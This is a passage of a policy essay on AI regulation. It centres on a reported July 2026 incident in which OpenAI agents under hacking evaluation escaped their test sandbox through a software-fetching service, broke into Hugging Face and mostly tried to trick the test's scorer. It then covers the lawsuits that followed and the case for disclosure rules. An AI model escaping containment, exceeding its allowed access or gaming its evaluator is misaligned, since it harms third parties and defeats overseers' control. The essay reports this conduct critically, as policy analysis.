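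China already requires some checks before release. Since August 2023, companies offering the public generative AI that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, which gives officials a chance to stop a product before it is released. However, the rules mostly cover what the AI tells users, including political content. A chatbot that avoids forbidden subjects could still be good at hacking, so officials would have to add tests for dangers of that kind.

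### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best test so far of how well reactive policy works for frontier AI. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally restrain them. KQED explains that OpenAI had confined the models to a test environment whose only connection to the open internet was a service that fetched software. The models found a flaw in that service, reached a machine with internet access and broke into Hugging Face.

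About 700 AI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research concluded that most of the agents were trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

The dates below for the attack and the investigation come from Forlini. The dates for the legal steps come from MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026), the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) and Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

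| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | The activity that led to the break-in began |
| 8–13 July | The main attack took place |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day |
| Early August | Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve evidence |
| 24 August | Alabama announced a subpoena |
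| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports |
| 30 September | California served a subpoena |
| 16 November | California sued |

Hugging Face stopped the attack itself, before anyone in government knew who was responsible. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it used its own AI to detect and analyse the intrusion. When it announced the break-in, it did not know whose agents were responsible. Neither did OpenAI, which contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

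The damage was small, so investigators had time to work out what had happened. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and no other customer-facing material, according to Xinhua. If the agents had disabled a hospital's computers, patients could have died a week before OpenAI realised it was responsible.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. According to KQED, the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Even a broader law would not have brought an earlier warning, because the reporting period begins when a company discovers an incident. A 15-day limit would have given OpenAI until 4 August and a 72-hour limit until 23 July, but OpenAI went public on 21 July. The week's delay happened because OpenAI's monitoring had failed to detect the attack, so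 a law requiring better monitoring during dangerous tests would have helped more than a shorter deadline.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and misled people about its safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In the complaint, he calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. No court has yet decided the case.

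The suit seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the unfair competition law. The complaint names two defendants and describes more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company that was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. California courts can also count a violation for each customer misled, which could make the total far larger. OpenAI might also have to give up profits.

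The more important remedy is a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models. Such an order could prevent another attack, even though the lawsuit is over past conduct. But the order would bind only OpenAI. California filed the suit 18 weeks after the main attack ended, and a final judgment could take years.

Criminal law is poorly suited to this kind of accident. A policy expert at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told KQED that a foreign state that did the same thing would probably face an indictment or sanctions. But US hacking law generally requires someone to have gained access intentionally, and prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI meant its agents to break in. Hugging Face's chief executive said OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies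 say*.

### Why disclosure has come first

| Measure | Harm addressed | Had it occurred when officials acted? | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Unfair or unsafe decisions | Yes, in some cases | The Commission can add uses to the list; dates need a new law |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Large-scale accidents and misuse | Not on a large scale | The Commission can change the computing threshold |
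| California's SB 53 | Catastrophe | No | Officials recommend updates yearly; legislators decide |
| New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophe | No | Legislators can amend it |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Catastrophe | No | Legislators can amend it |
| White House accord | Unintended hacking; biological and chemical attacks | Hacking, yes; attacks with weapons, no | Companies can abandon it; Congress can make it law |

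Of these measures, only the AI Act gives officials a clear power to withdraw a model because of what it might do. The American state laws rely on companies to reveal dangers and fix them.

Governments have good reasons to start with disclosure rules. They cost companies little, do not keep useful models from the public and are easy to repeal. They can also produce the evidence that later rules need. For the reports on Hugging Face, for example, outside investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and how they reasoned. Legislators can now base a rule about isolating dangerous tests on a real failure, which nobody could have done when the legislature was considering SB 1047. Within four months of those reports, members of Congress had proposed three bills that included a power to block models. The reports were not the only influence, since other companies also disclosed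 incidents, but opponents find it harder to dismiss specific evidence than a hypothetical danger.

However, that evidence did not come from a disclosure law. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI chose to publish its account and invite the investigators. Companies can also choose to say less. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. KQED notes that several other major developers have revealed nothing similar, which does not mean that nothing happened. (Meta has since disclosed an incident of its own, according to Mascellino.)

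SB 53 produces little of this evidence because it largely doesn't require companies to report near misses. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from planes that almost collide, and would learn much less if airlines had to report only fatal crashes. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a large model acted without a user's request in a way that clearly raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. That requirement might well have covered the Hugging Face attack. A state that chooses disclosure to gather evidence has little reason to exempt such incidents. Companies might look less hard for failures they had to report, but a legislature could reduce that problem by keeping routine reports confidential and penalising only concealment.

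The more serious criticism is that disclosure comes too late even when it works. Someone has to notice a failure, officials have to understand it, legislators have to pass a law and companies need time to comply. New York's law took effect more than 18 months after legislators passed the bill. Meanwhile, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have warned in a letter that organisations have only months to prepare for cyberattacks that use AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* points out that the letter contained no commitments or deadlines.

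One of the outside investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". That is one person's judgement, and the incidents companies have reported since then count somewhat against it. But a government that relies on disclosure is assuming that the next serious failure will also be small enough to learn from. It can make this less risky by now giving a regulator the power to suspend a model or a dangerous test, and using the evidence from disclosure to decide when the regulator exercises it.
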